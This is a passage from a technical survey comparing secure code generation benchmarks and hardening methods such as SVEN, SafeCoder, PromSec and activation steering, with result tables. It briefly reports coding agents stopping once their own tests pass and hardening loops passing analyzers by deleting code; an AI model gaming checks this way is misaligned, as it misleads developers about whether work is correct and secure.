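| No reminder | 53.6% | 59.5% | 32.9% | 31.8% |
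| General reminder | 45.5% | 47.7% | 34.5% | 35.1% |
| List of vulnerabilities | 41.0% | 45.9% | 35.4% | 39.0% |

Without a reminder, the agent wrote more working programs but no more secure ones. With the list of vulnerabilities, the share of programs from the model alone that worked but were vulnerable fell from 20.7% to 5.6%. The joint score rose by only 2.5 percentage points, because much of the code that had been vulnerable no longer worked. Vero and colleagues point out that the list is also unrealistic, since developers rarely know every danger in advance.

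### Low scores on DualGauge

DualGauge has 307 tasks, which Patir and colleagues rewrote from three older collections, including Fu and colleagues' CodeGuard+. The prompts are plain descriptions with no starting code, function signature or framework. The tasks have an average of 6.2 functional tests and 6.1 security tests each, and the security tests cover 90 CWE entries.

Patir and colleagues use a small language model, GPT-5 nano, to judge the security tests from the code, its output and a record of which lines ran. They use a model because output alone can be ambiguous. For example, two programs may both return nothing when given a dangerous path, even though one rejected the path and the other tried to open the file.

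The 2026 results cover ten models and three coding agents. All ten models have joint scores below 15% in every language. The table lists four of the models, then the agents.

| System | Correct, Python | Secure, Python | Both, Python | Both, C++ | Both, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium thinking | 38.6% | 34.5% | 14.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, thinking | 33.9% | 24.0% | 10.2% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
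| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 20.2% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 29.5% | 20.3% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 46.7% | 50.7% | 24.3% | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.4 | 27.3% | 29.6% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 21.7% | 19.4% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Extra attempts raise joint scores but don't close the gap. With five attempts per task, GPT-5's joint score across the three languages rose from 10.3% to 23.7%.

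#### The effect of requiring every test to pass

Scores on DualGauge are low largely because a program has to pass all of about twelve tests to count as a success. In Python, GPT-5 passed 73.2% of the individual functional tests and 72.7% of the security tests. But it passed all the functional tests on only 38.6% of tasks, all the security tests on 34.5%, and all the tests of both kinds on 14.8%. That last figure would be only about 2% if each of twelve tests had an independent 73% chance of passing.

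The strict rule makes sense for security because an attacker needs only one vulnerability. Patir and colleagues examined ten programs that had failed to control their input and found that nine contained a check that looked reasonable but missed the attack. Some code, like the version of `read_file` that deletes every `../`, would withstand a simple attack but not a better one.

It is harder to defend for correctness. Of 15 functional failures examined, 14 were problems with the form of the output, not the underlying computation. For example, programs wrapped the answer in an unexpected format, or ran from the command line when the tests required a server. The prompts don't specify these details, so the models have to guess, and a developer could often correct a wrong guess quickly.

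Grading errors also build up over many tests. On 153 human-labelled security cases, the judge passed about 86% of those that should have passed. If its mistakes were independent, a perfectly secure program would pass all six of its security tests only 40% of the time. Codex's security rate is higher than that, at 50.7%, which suggests that the mistakes cluster in certain programs and so lower scores less. The judge also passes some insecure code, which raises scores. When Patir and colleagues simulated these errors, the top model almost never changed, so the rankings are more reliable than the scores.

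The judge's instructions are another reason for low scores. Patir and colleagues write that a program passes if the attack fails, whatever defence it uses. But they instruct the judge to fail code that has no security control, even if the attack fails. CWEval and BaxBench would usually pass such a program.

#### Size, thinking and specialization

Patir and colleagues tested 42 model configurations in Python and concluded that no feature of a model reliably raises the joint score. Increasing extended thinking, where a model reasons at length before it answers, raised GPT-5's joint score from 10.5% to 13.9% and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 8.3% to 5.5%, but made almost no difference to Claude Opus 4.7's. Specialized coding models beat general models from the same family in two comparisons and lost in two.

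Their conclusion fits the data on size less well. In the two families where they compared a range of sizes, the joint score mostly rose with size. Qwen3 went from 0.4% with 0.6 billion parameters to 8.3% with 32 billion, and Gemma 3 from 1.1% with one billion to 6.9% with 27 billion, so even the largest model in each family failed more than nine tasks in ten. The rise was uneven. Qwen3 fell from 6.6% with 8 billion parameters to 5.6% with 14 billion, and Gemma 3 gained only 0.3 points between 12 and 27 billion.

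Many of these differences could be due to chance, because each model wrote only one program per task. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's score of 14.8% runs from 10.6% to 19.3%.

#### Why the agents differ

Codex and OpenHands used the same model, GPT-5.4, but Codex's joint score in Python was more than twice as high. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.7 without an agent. Codex scored well above GPT-5, but the agent may not be the reason, because GPT-5.4 is newer and Patir and colleagues did not test it without an agent.

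OpenHands spent more than half its recorded actions on chores such as listing folders and looking for project instructions, although its workspace was empty, which may partly explain its low score. The agents also wrote their own tests and stopped once those passed, even if the code would fail the benchmark's tests. Patir and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks that start without any code, since these agents are designed to work with existing code and tests.

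### Agents in existing projects

SusVibes, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives agents 200 tasks in real software projects. Each task involves code that once needed a security fix. The agent is told to follow good security practice but not told about the old flaw. Its code must pass the functional tests and then hidden tests that come from the original fix. The security company Endor Labs introduced the Agent Security League, a public ranking based on SusVibes, in *Is AI coding safe?* and keeps it up to date.

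*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports September 2026 results for three Anthropic models, all run in Claude Code. Because the projects are public, a model may have memorized the original fix during training or may find it in the project's history. The ranking counts confirmed cases of either as failures.

| Model | Correct | Correct and secure | Correct and secure, with memorised fixes allowed |
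|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 46.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 31.8% |

Fable 5.1 ranked first among all the combinations, although half of its solutions worked but were vulnerable. Opus 5 ranks first instead if memorised fixes are allowed. A language model makes the final decision on suspicious cases, so its mistakes could change the ranking.

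The choice of agent affected correctness more than the joint score. In Endor Labs' *GPT-5.5 sets a new code security record with Cursor, not Codex*, GPT-5.5 produced working code on 87.2% of tasks in Cursor and 61.5% in Codex, but its joint scores were 23.5% and 20.1%.

Joint scores have risen quickly. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 17.3% in March 2026, less than half of what Fable 5.1 reached in September. Changes to the ranking may account for a small part of the rise, as a later table, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, lists Codex with GPT-5.4 at 21.8%.

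Other benchmarks also use real projects. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues) recreates 105 situations in which human developers introduced vulnerabilities into C and C++ code, so that researchers can compare agents with people fairly. *RealSec-bench* (2026) tested five models and found that general security guidelines in the prompt did not reliably prevent vulnerabilities and often led to code that did not compile.

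### Why scores differ between benchmarks

The benchmarks differ in how much code they ask for, how thoroughly they attack it, and what they tell the model about security.

| Benchmark | What the model writes | Security checks for each task | Security advice in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | One function | Tests for one weakness | None |
| SeCodePLT | One function or part of one | Tests or rules for one weakness | Optional reminder |
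| SecCodeBench-V2 | One function in a project | Attacks on one weakness, or a panel of models | Hints in half the versions |
| BaxBench | A whole backend | Attacks on 3.3 weaknesses on average | None in the main results |
| DualGauge | A program from a plain description | 6.1 tests on average | None |
| Agent Security League | Changes to an existing project | Tests from the original fix | A request to follow good practice |

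More tests mean more chances to fail, so a model can score lower on DualGauge than on CWEval without writing worse code. Scores can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. *DUALGUAGE* (Pathak, 2025) reports results from an earlier version of DualGauge with 287 tasks, different tests and a different grader. GPT-5 with medium thinking had a joint score of 6.0% in that version and 8.0% to 14.8% in the later one, depending on the language. It passed about 72% of individual functional tests in the earlier version and 73% of those in Python in the later one, but its pass rate on individual security tests rose from 49% to 73%. The model's name and thinking level were the same, so the change in the security pass rate probably came mostly from the tests and the grader.

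The wording of a task can also reveal the security risk. SeCodePLT keeps its security reminders separate, but the main description of one of its file-handling tasks requires the function to ensure that the requested file is inside the allowed folder. This tells the model how to prevent path traversal, whereas in CWEval it would have to identify the risk itself.

Larger tasks and vague descriptions both leave more room for ordinary mistakes. Vero and colleagues replaced plain-text descriptions with a formal specification of each backend's interface, which DualGauge does not provide. Correctness rose by 7 to 9 percentage points for the three models they tested, and joint scores rose by 3 to 5 points.

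A model that scores 35% on BaxBench is therefore not necessarily safer than one that scores 15% on DualGauge. The three models at the start of this section ranked in the same order across benchmarks, but this is only weak evidence that rankings carry over, because one of the models is much weaker than the others. Comparing a hardened model with its base model on the same benchmark avoids most of these problems if the tasks, prompts and grader stay the same.

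## Retests of published hardening methods on both measures

Two studies have compared hardened models with their base models on tasks that test correctness and security together. In 2024, Fu and colleagues retested one published method and introduced another. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026), the final version of the study that introduced SAFE@k, then tested four methods on seven models. Most methods did much worse on the joint score than their original papers suggested, and many scored below the base model.

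### Training on vulnerable and fixed code

SVEN, a method by He and Vechev, trains two prefixes, one that steers a model towards secure code and one that steers it towards vulnerable code. A developer who wants secure code attaches only the secure prefix. The prefixes add about 0.1% to the model's parameters.

The training data consists of 803 pairs of functions from before and after a security fix, covering nine CWE entries. Most of each function is the same in both versions, and only the changed part makes it secure or vulnerable. SVEN therefore treats changed and unchanged code differently. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

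```
loss = L_LM + w_CT × L_CT + w_KL × L_KL
```

L_LM is low when the secure prefix makes the fixed code likely and the vulnerable prefix makes the original code likely. L_CT is low when each prefix makes its own version of the code more likely than the other prefix does. Both terms apply only to the changed code. L_KL applies to the unchanged code and measures how far a prefix moves the model's predictions from the base model's.

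The weights w_CT and w_KL balance security against correctness. With CodeGen-2.7B, He and Vechev found that raising w_CT above 4 badly damaged correctness, while raising w_KL above 1.6 weakened the effect on security. They acknowledge that L_KL is only an indirect proxy for correctness. Training never runs the code, and one wrong token can break a program.

SVEN's effect on security was robust in the original tests. The security rate stayed at 100% when He and Vechev reworded a database task in 16 ways. SVEN's prefixes also raised the security rate on some weaknesses outside the training data, from 53.4% to 77.1% on four CWE entries and from 49.1% to 57.3% on another 13. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) have since tried adversarial prompts on defences of this type in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*.

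SafeCoder builds security into instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Each security example has a request, a secure answer and a vulnerable answer. In one example the request is for a function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure answer uses 2,048 bits and the vulnerable one uses 1,024, which is too short. Training applies a different penalty to each version, and only to the tokens that differ:

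```
secure version:      −log p(token)
vulnerable version:  −log(1 − p(token))
```

Suppose `1024` is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 60%. The penalty is 0.92, and it drops to 0.11 if training lowers the probability to 10%. SafeCoder mixes these examples with ordinary instruction data in the same training run, so the model trains on general tasks and security at the same time.

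The SafeCoder researchers searched 145 million GitHub commits for likely security fixes and kept those where CodeQL found a vulnerability before the change and none after it. After balancing the set, they had 465 training examples. The full training set, which also included He and Vechev's data, covered 25 CWE entries and six languages.

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* reports that adding SafeCoder to ordinary instruction tuning raised CodeLlama-7B's security rate from 66.6% to 91.2%, while its pass@1 on HumanEval fell only from 36.8% to 35.9%. But CodeQL was used both to measure security and to select much of the training data, so the model may partly have learned to write code that CodeQL accepts. SafeCoder also did little for weaknesses missing from its training data. Across the four models tested on these, the security rate rose by 9.7 percentage points for one, barely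 changed for two, and fell by 4 points for the other.

### Controlling the tokens or rewriting the prompt

Fu and colleagues' constrained decoding needs no training. For each task, a person writes constraints, which are phrases that the code must contain or avoid. For C code that turns numbers into text, a constraint might require `snprintf`, which limits how much it writes to memory, instead of `sprintf`, which does not. For code that looks up an item in a list, a template supplies a check that the position is neither negative nor past the end.

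Their main algorithm, Constrained Beam Sampling, builds several partial programs, called beams, at once. At each step it extends them with sampled tokens, avoiding any that could lead to a banned phrase. It also creates versions with the next token of a required phrase forced in. It groups the candidates by how much of the required phrases they contain and keeps the most likely ones from each group. Without this grouping, the algorithm could discard a program with a security check because the model assigns the check a low probability.

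PromSec works through the prompt, so it can also harden commercial models whose weights and decoding are out of reach. Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues (2024), in *PromSec*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. The language model writes code, and a static analyzer counts the weaknesses in it.
2. If the analyzer finds none, the loop stops and returns the code.
3. Otherwise, PromSec turns the code into a graph of its structure. A separate neural network, trained to remove weaknesses while keeping the graph similar to the original, edits it.
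4. PromSec converts the graph back into code and asks the language model what prompt could have produced that code.
5. The language model answers the new prompt, and the loop starts again.

The loop also stops after a set number of rounds. Nazzal and colleagues report that PromSec resolved all the vulnerabilities in their code, including those that a competing method left behind, and preserved the code's intended function. They also report that it needed less than a tenth of the time and model queries.

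However, PromSec's loop has no functional test. An empty function has no weaknesses, so it satisfies the stopping rule. If the repair in step 3 deletes part of the task, the prompt in step 4 may leave that part out too, and the model will no longer receive that part of the user's request.

The original results for these methods are hard to compare. SVEN's main security test had 18 scenarios and SafeCoder's had 60, both graded by CodeQL, while PromSec's researchers used other analyzers. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that such differences in datasets and analyzers rule out a fair comparison.

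### SVEN on the CodeGuard+ benchmark

CodeGuard+, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, added functional tests to security prompts that had lacked them. Its 91 prompts are in Python, C and C++ and cover 34 CWE entries. The researchers adapted 31 of them from Pearce and colleagues and 60 from another collection, SecurityEval. They counted a program as secure only if neither CodeQL nor a second analyzer, Sonar, found a vulnerability.

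They tested SVEN on CodeGen-2.7B, one of the models in the original paper, with two ordinary decoding methods. Nucleus sampling picks each token at random from the most likely candidates. Beam sampling develops several partial programs at once, like Constrained Beam Sampling but without constraints. The last column of the table shows pass@1 minus secure-pass@1.

| Model and decoding | Security rate | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Works but vulnerable |
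|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, nucleus | 53.65% | 49.89% | 26.07% | 23.82% |
| SVEN, nucleus | 71.91% | 42.95% | 29.14% | 13.81% |
| CodeGen, beam | 54.08% | 61.35% | 33.77% | 27.58% |
| SVEN, beam | 67.42% | 55.24% | 36.30% | 18.94% |
| CodeGen, constrained beam | 79.12% | 61.05% | 51.25% | 9.80% |
| SVEN, constrained beam | 79.38% | 54.20% | 46.26% | 7.94% |

With nucleus sampling, SVEN raised the security rate by 18.26 percentage points but secure-pass@1 by only 3.07, while pass@1 fell by 6.94. SVEN still helped, because the share of programs that worked but were vulnerable fell by 10 points. But a net gain in working, secure programs accounted for only about 3 of those points, and a net loss of working programs accounted for the other 7.

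Switching the base model from nucleus to beam sampling raised secure-pass@1 by 7.7 points, more than twice as much as SVEN did. The gain came from generating more programs that worked, as beam sampling is not designed to improve security.

Fu and colleagues also looked at the 33 prompts that test for weaknesses covered by SVEN's training data. On 11 of them, SVEN matched or beat the base model's security rate but had a lower secure-pass@1. On one of these, a prompt for a web page that greets a user by name, SVEN raised the security rate from 22.8% to 100% but lowered secure-pass@1 from 18% to 4%. Secure-pass@1 fell most, from 76% to 2%, on a prompt for code to unsubscribe an email address. SVEN often left the database query there unfinished, in one case writing only `SELECT?`, which can't be exploited because it doesn't do anything.

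With beam sampling, SVEN's secure-pass@1 was 51.09% on the 33 prompts whose weaknesses were in its training data and 27.88% on the other 58. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that SVEN does not generalise. But CodeGen with constrained decoding, which had no security training, also scored lower on the 58 prompts, with 44.26% compared with about 64% on the 33, as implied by its overall score. The 58 prompts are therefore probably harder, which could explain much of SVEN's drop.

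### What constrained decoding presupposes

Constrained decoding reached a secure-pass@1 of 51.25% on CodeGen, about 17 points above ordinary beam sampling (33.77%), which is the fairest comparison. Correctness hardly changed. On larger models, constrained decoding reduced correctness but still raised secure-pass@1. For CodeLlama-34B, pass@1 fell from 81.65% to 69.84% and secure-pass@1 rose from 48.99% to 60.85%.

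These gains depend on somebody knowing the danger in advance. To write a constraint for `read_file`, a developer must realise that path traversal is possible and know a library function that prevents it. Fu and colleagues say that an undergraduate security course is enough to write their constraints, but many developers have not taken one, and those who have may still not notice that a task is risky. For 42 of the 91 prompts, the constraint was to use a safe library, so the person writing it had already solved much of the security problem.

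This also affects the study's comparison with GPT-4, which scored 47.45% without constraints. All six open base models scored higher with constrained decoding, including some with only about 3 billion parameters, but GPT-4 had to identify each danger without that help.

Constrained decoding also sometimes fails to include the required phrases, so Fu and colleagues generated up to 100 programs for each prompt to collect ten that met the constraints. They scored only those ten and gave a prompt zero if no program met its constraints. A coding tool could discard failures in the same way, but its users would wait longer.

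Fu and colleagues found that MuCoLa, an algorithm that drafts a whole program and then repeatedly adjusts all its tokens, could include a phrase needed for security but put it where it had no effect. In C, for example, code that requests memory must check that it received some before using it, so a later check is useless. MuCoLa also confused similar punctuation marks, which matters far more in code than in ordinary text. On StarCoder2-3B, it had the highest conditional security score in the study, 66.66%, but fewer than half of its programs worked. Its secure-pass@1 was 39.60%, lower than the 46.12% from ordinary beam sampling.

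### Four methods on seven models

Dai and colleagues tested SVEN, SafeCoder, constrained decoding and PromSec on five open models: StarCoder-1B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama, Mistral and Qwen2.5-Coder. They skipped PromSec on StarCoder because it does not suit a model that only completes code. They tested only PromSec on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o because the other methods need access to a model's weights or decoding. In total, they tested 21 combinations of model and method.

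Dai and colleagues used two sets of Python tasks. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks with an average of 5.6 functional tests each. SecCodePLT+ has 1,201 tasks from an early version of SeCodePLT, for which they created an average of 7.5 tests each. A program counted as secure only if CodeQL, Bearer and Bandit all found nothing, a stricter check than CodeQL alone, which passed nearly everything on these tasks. They also reproduced the methods' published CodeQL results on the original datasets, so faulty copies of the methods probably don't explain the poor results that followed.

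On BigCodeBench, Dai and colleagues found that SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec generally lowered secure-pass@1. PromSec cut it by more than half on Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. Constrained decoding raised the score on CodeLlama and Mistral but not on DeepSeek-Coder or StarCoder. Of the 21 differences from the base models, 15 were statistically significant at the 5% level, including 13 losses and the two gains from constrained decoding.

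The results for the commercial models show how PromSec can improve security and still lower the joint score. The third row is again pass@1 minus secure-pass@1.

| BigCodeBench | GPT-3.5-Turbo | With PromSec | GPT-4o | With PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.5078 | 0.3166 | 0.6043 | 0.4622 |
| secure-pass@1 | 0.3219 | 0.2447 | 0.3771 | 0.3561 |
| Works but vulnerable | 0.1859 | 0.0719 | 0.2272 | 0.1061 |
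| SAFE@1 | 0.4445 | 0.3810 | 0.4794 | 0.4765 |

PromSec more than halved the share of programs that worked but were vulnerable. A developer who used every working program would ship far fewer vulnerabilities but have fewer good programs to choose from. Giving partial credit made little difference to these results. SAFE@1 fell by 14% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, although the figure in the paper's text is 28%, and it hardly changed for GPT-4o.

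PromSec also fell well short of removing every vulnerability. Bandit, one of the analyzers PromSec can use in its loop, still flagged about 15% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's programs and 25% of GPT-4o's.

GPT-4o's lower joint score could be due to chance (p = 0.29). That p-value matches a test that treats the two sets of programs as unrelated. Both sets were written for the same tasks, so a test that compared them task by task might have detected a smaller effect.

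The fall in GPT-4o's score is also the net result of larger changes in both directions. The base model wrote working, secure code for 430 tasks, and the model hardened with PromSec did so for 406. The percentages Dai and colleagues report for how often good programs went wrong imply that at least 74 of the 430 did. PromSec must therefore have produced working, secure code for at least 50 tasks where the base model had failed.

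### How vulnerable code became secure but useless

Dai and colleagues examined by hand some of the programs that stopped working after hardening. They took the BigCodeBench tasks where DeepSeek-Coder's original program worked but was vulnerable, and the hardened version passed the analyzers but no longer worked. SVEN did this to 69 of 146 such programs. The table shows why programs stopped working under each method.

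| Reason | SVEN | SafeCoder | Constrained decoding | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the vulnerable code | 52 | 12 | 21 | 58 |
| Wrote junk | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ignored the instructions | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Still vulnerable, but the analyzers missed it | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other, such as missing imports | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 69 | 20 | 31 | 63 |

Deleted code accounts for 143 of the 183 cases. These include the function with no body that a model produced in place of a working file-handling solution. Some of the junk output repeated the word "task". In the eight cases where the analyzers missed a vulnerability, the code no longer worked and was still insecure.

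PromSec had the highest proportion of deletions, at 92%. This fits its design, since deleting vulnerable lines is an easy way to pass an analyzer's checks and nothing in the loop tests whether the program still works.

The hand inspection covers only one model's initially vulnerable programs, but the methods also broke many programs in which the analyzers had found no vulnerability. On BigCodeBench, averaged over the 21 combinations, 49% of the programs that had been working and secure stopped working but passed the security checks, as did 21% of those that had been working but vulnerable. The paper gives these averages as 42% and 10%, which do not match the entries in its table.

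The methods damaged programs in which the analyzers had found no vulnerabilities. Removing vulnerabilities can't explain this damage, so it suggests that the methods also made the models worse at programming in general.

Some of the most striking percentages come from very few programs. For example, constrained decoding apparently broke 80% of StarCoder's working but vulnerable programs, which could mean only four programs out of five.

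### When secure code became vulnerable

Hardening sometimes introduced a vulnerability. One BigCodeBench task is to write code that copies data from an Excel spreadsheet into a new file, then reads the new file and returns its contents. Qwen2.5-Coder's original code safely used a data-handling library to read and write the spreadsheet. With constrained decoding, the model's code instead put the file names into a `cp` command and ran it in the system shell. An attacker who controls a file name could use it to run other commands.

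By Dai and colleagues' averages, about 4% of the secure programs on BigCodeBench and 7% of those on SecCodePLT+ became vulnerable, whether or not they worked. On BigCodeBench, fewer than 2% of secure programs became vulnerable and kept working under any combination of method and model. The highest rate on SecCodePLT+ was 24%, for PromSec on DeepSeek-Coder, which is consistent with 10 of 41 programs.

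Some of these changes may be due to chance rather than hardening, because a model can write a safe program on one attempt and a vulnerable one on the next. The percentages do not separate this variation from the effect of the method. Dai and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiments three times and found consistent results, but repeating every experiment would have taken a lot of computing time, as one full run took 430 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

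### Objections to the retests

The results on SecCodePLT+ are the weakest part of Dai and colleagues' study. To create the functional tests, they had the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B read a correct reference solution to each task and write inputs for it. They then ran the solution on those inputs and recorded its outputs as the expected answers. They inspected the inputs and repaired faulty tests, but a program could still fail for handling an unspecified detail differently from the reference solution.

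GPT-4o passed all the tests on only 8.74% of these tasks, compared with 60.43% on BigCodeBench. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tasks, but overly specific tests could have the same effect. With so few successes, the scores are weak evidence about the methods. With PromSec, GPT-4o's total of correct and secure programs fell from 48 to 42, and only two of the 21 differences in secure-pass@1 were statistically significant. The researchers argue that adding tests would lower the pass rates further and so support their conclusion. But more tests would also lower the base models' scores, and the conclusion depends on the difference between base and hardened models.

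BigCodeBench avoids this problem because it came with its own tests. However, its designers did not build the tasks around particular vulnerabilities, so the flaws found may not be ones that a method was meant to prevent. In one set of programs, Bearer's most common finding, with 200 cases, was risky cryptography, which SVEN's training data did not cover. More than half of SVEN's training functions were in C or C++, while all the retest tasks were in Python. SVEN may therefore improve security more on the weaknesses and languages it was designed for. This mismatch does not explain why its programs stopped working, and Fu and colleagues found a loss of correctness on a benchmark that included C and C++.

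Dai and colleagues gave constrained decoding some advantages but may also have put it at a disadvantage, so their study is not a clean test of the method. They chose constraints for the weaknesses that the scanners found in the base model's code, and then used the same scanners to evaluate the results. Because wrongly indented Python does not run, they also used a script to correct the indentation of the programs that constrained decoding produced with CodeLlama and Mistral. Those are the two models on which the method raised the joint score. However, they chose constraints by weakness type, and these may fit a task less well than the constraints Fu and colleagues wrote by hand for each prompt.

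The models are also old and mostly small. Dai and colleagues chose them to match the original papers, and argue that the problems come from the methods' design. That is plausible for PromSec, whose loop would accept an empty function from any model, but less certain for SVEN and SafeCoder, where the damage varied between models of similar size. SafeCoder clearly lowered secure-pass@1 on CodeLlama but made no detectable difference on Qwen2.5-Coder. PromSec also did less harm to GPT-4o than to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

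The size of these losses may therefore not carry over to current models. The compilation failures in *RealSec-bench* are some evidence that the trade-off persists, though that study tested security prompts rather than these four methods. *SECODEPLT* now includes its own tests, so researchers could repeat the comparison on newer models without relying on Dai and colleagues' generated tests.

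## Experiments on steering activations and combining weights

Some newer hardening methods directly change a model's activations or weights. Activation steering alters the values a model computes while it writes, and weight combination adds and subtracts the weights learned in separate training runs.

In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) computed a separate correction for each weakness type and applied it only when a simple classifier detected a risk in the model's activations. They reported that the security rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose by 8.9% and its pass@1 on HumanEval by 2.1%. The two figures come from different tasks, so this is single-axis reporting. Four studies from 2026 evaluate security and some form of correctness on the same programs.

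### From pairs of programs to a steering vector

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. SCS-Code, which Wendlinger and colleagues presented in March 2026, turns these numbers into a steering vector in four steps:

1. Take two programs that do the same job, one secure and one vulnerable. In one pair, both programs list the contents of a folder that the user names. The secure program passes the name to the `ls` command as a separate argument, while the vulnerable one joins it to the command and runs the result in the system shell.
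2. Put both programs in one prompt, labelled (A) and (B), and ask the model to choose one.
3. Add the secure program's letter as the answer and record the activations at one layer. Then do the same with the vulnerable program's letter.
4. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, and average the differences over all the pairs.

The secure program is (A) in about half the prompts, so any difference between the letters themselves cancels out. The result is a list of 4,096 numbers, which the method adds to the activations of every token at that layer while the model reads the prompt and writes the code:

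```
v = average over pairs of [ activations(secure answer) − activations(vulnerable answer) ]

activations ← activations + α × v
```

The strength, α, is 1 in the main experiments, and a negative value pushes the model towards vulnerable code. To choose the layer, the researchers added the vector at each layer in turn and counted how many of the model's (A) or (B) choices changed. Middle layers had the largest effect, and early and late ones had almost none. The model was easier to push towards the vulnerable choice than towards the secure one.

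The researchers built a vector from Python pairs and used it for every programming language. Fifty pairs were enough, because adding hundreds more barely changed the vector's direction.

Steering can only help if a model's activations already contain information about security. When Yu and colleagues asked CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder models whether code was vulnerable, most did little better than guessing, but a simple classifier using the same models' activations was much more accurate. Wendlinger and colleagues show an example in which the activations point away from the security vector as the model processes a password function that uses MD5, an outdated algorithm. They conclude that models often represent a flaw internally while writing it. *SoK* (2026) reports a similar gap in models' behaviour. Models that understood secure-coding principles better also wrote more code that was both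 correct and secure, but many programs still did not follow those principles.

### SCS-Code on CodeGuard+

Wendlinger and colleagues tested six models on Fu and colleagues' CodeGuard+ benchmark. The last column is pass@1 minus secure-pass@1.

| Model, without → with steering | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | Works but vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% → 53.1% | 33.0% → 34.9% | 19.9% → 18.2% |
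| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.9% → 78.8% | 49.7% → 52.9% | 26.2% → 25.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.2% → 76.5% | 44.2% → 48.7% | 29.0% → 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 80.3% → 84.4% | 52.8% → 60.3% | 27.5% → 24.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 68.1% → 65.7% | 42.1% → 48.2% | 26.0% → 17.5% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 73.0% → 72.9% | 45.5% → 46.4% | 27.5% → 26.5% |

The joint score rose for every model, although StarCoder2's gain is within the margin of error. CodeLlama improved by writing far fewer programs that worked but were vulnerable. Llama 3.1 wrote almost as many of these as before, and nearly all of its 3.2-point gain came from writing more programs that worked.

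To check whether any disturbance of the same size would help, the researchers added random vectors to Llama 3.1. Its joint score was 49.0%, slightly below the 49.7% it scored without steering, so the direction matters. However, steering the model towards vulnerable code did not lower its score, which was 50.6%.

The security rate can mislead when it is used to choose the steering strength, α. On Llama 3.1, the security rate kept rising as α increased from 0 to 3, from 65.2% to 67.4%. The joint score in this test rose from 49.3% without steering to a peak of 52.9% at α = 1, then fell to 48.4% at α = 3. Tuning on the security rate would therefore have selected α = 3, which had the lowest joint score of the three settings.

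### When the security rate reverses the ranking

Wendlinger and colleagues also compared SCS-Code with SafeCoder, the fine-tuning method, and with a comment at the top of the file that stresses security.

| CodeGuard+ | Security rate | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 69.2% | 68.1% | 42.1% |
| CodeLlama with SafeCoder | 79.8% | 35.0% | 25.5% |
| CodeLlama with SCS-Code | 72.0% | 65.7% | 48.2% |
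| StarCoder2 | 61.3% | 73.0% | 45.5% |
| StarCoder2 with security comment | 81.7% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| StarCoder2 with SCS-Code | 64.1% | 72.9% | 46.4% |
| Mistral | 62.5% | 73.2% | 44.2% |
| Mistral with SafeCoder | 73.6% | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Mistral with SCS-Code | 64.8% | 76.5% | 48.7% |

On CodeLlama, SafeCoder has the best security rate and the worst joint score. The same is true of the security comment on StarCoder2, which often responded to it by writing more comments and no code.

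On Mistral, the joint scores of SCS-Code and SafeCoder are closer than the paper suggests. The paper's comparison of methods gives Mistral with SCS-Code a joint score of 42.2%, but all four figures in that row match those for unsteered CodeLlama elsewhere in the paper, which looks like a copying error. The table above uses the figures from the paper's main steering experiment, which put the two methods almost level on the joint score. However, 16.6% of Mistral's programs worked but were vulnerable with SafeCoder, compared with 27.8% with SCS-Code, so a developer who uses any program that works would be safer with SafeCoder.

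Constrained decoding had a higher joint score than steering on both models where the researchers compared them, with 59.2% against 52.9% on Llama 3.1 and 62.4% against 60.3% on DeepSeek-Coder. Combining the two methods raised the scores to 61.6% and 63.5%. Constrained decoding has an advantage on this benchmark because Fu and colleagues wrote constraints by hand for the benchmark's prompts, while SCS-Code used one general vector for each model.

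### CWEval and the effect of ten attempts

On CWEval, which tests code by attacking it instead of scanning it, SCS-Code raised secure-pass@1 on all four models tested, but only by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. It also scored slightly higher than constrained decoding on Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-Coder. The CodeLlama results show that the choice of k matters.

| CodeLlama on CWEval | pass@1 | secure-pass@1 | secure-pass@10 |
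|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 40.5% | 19.0% | 38.9% |
| SafeCoder | 8.8% | 4.6% | 19.5% |
| Security comment | 27.4% | 13.1% | 51.0% |
| SCS-Code | 38.9% | 20.1% | 41.7% |
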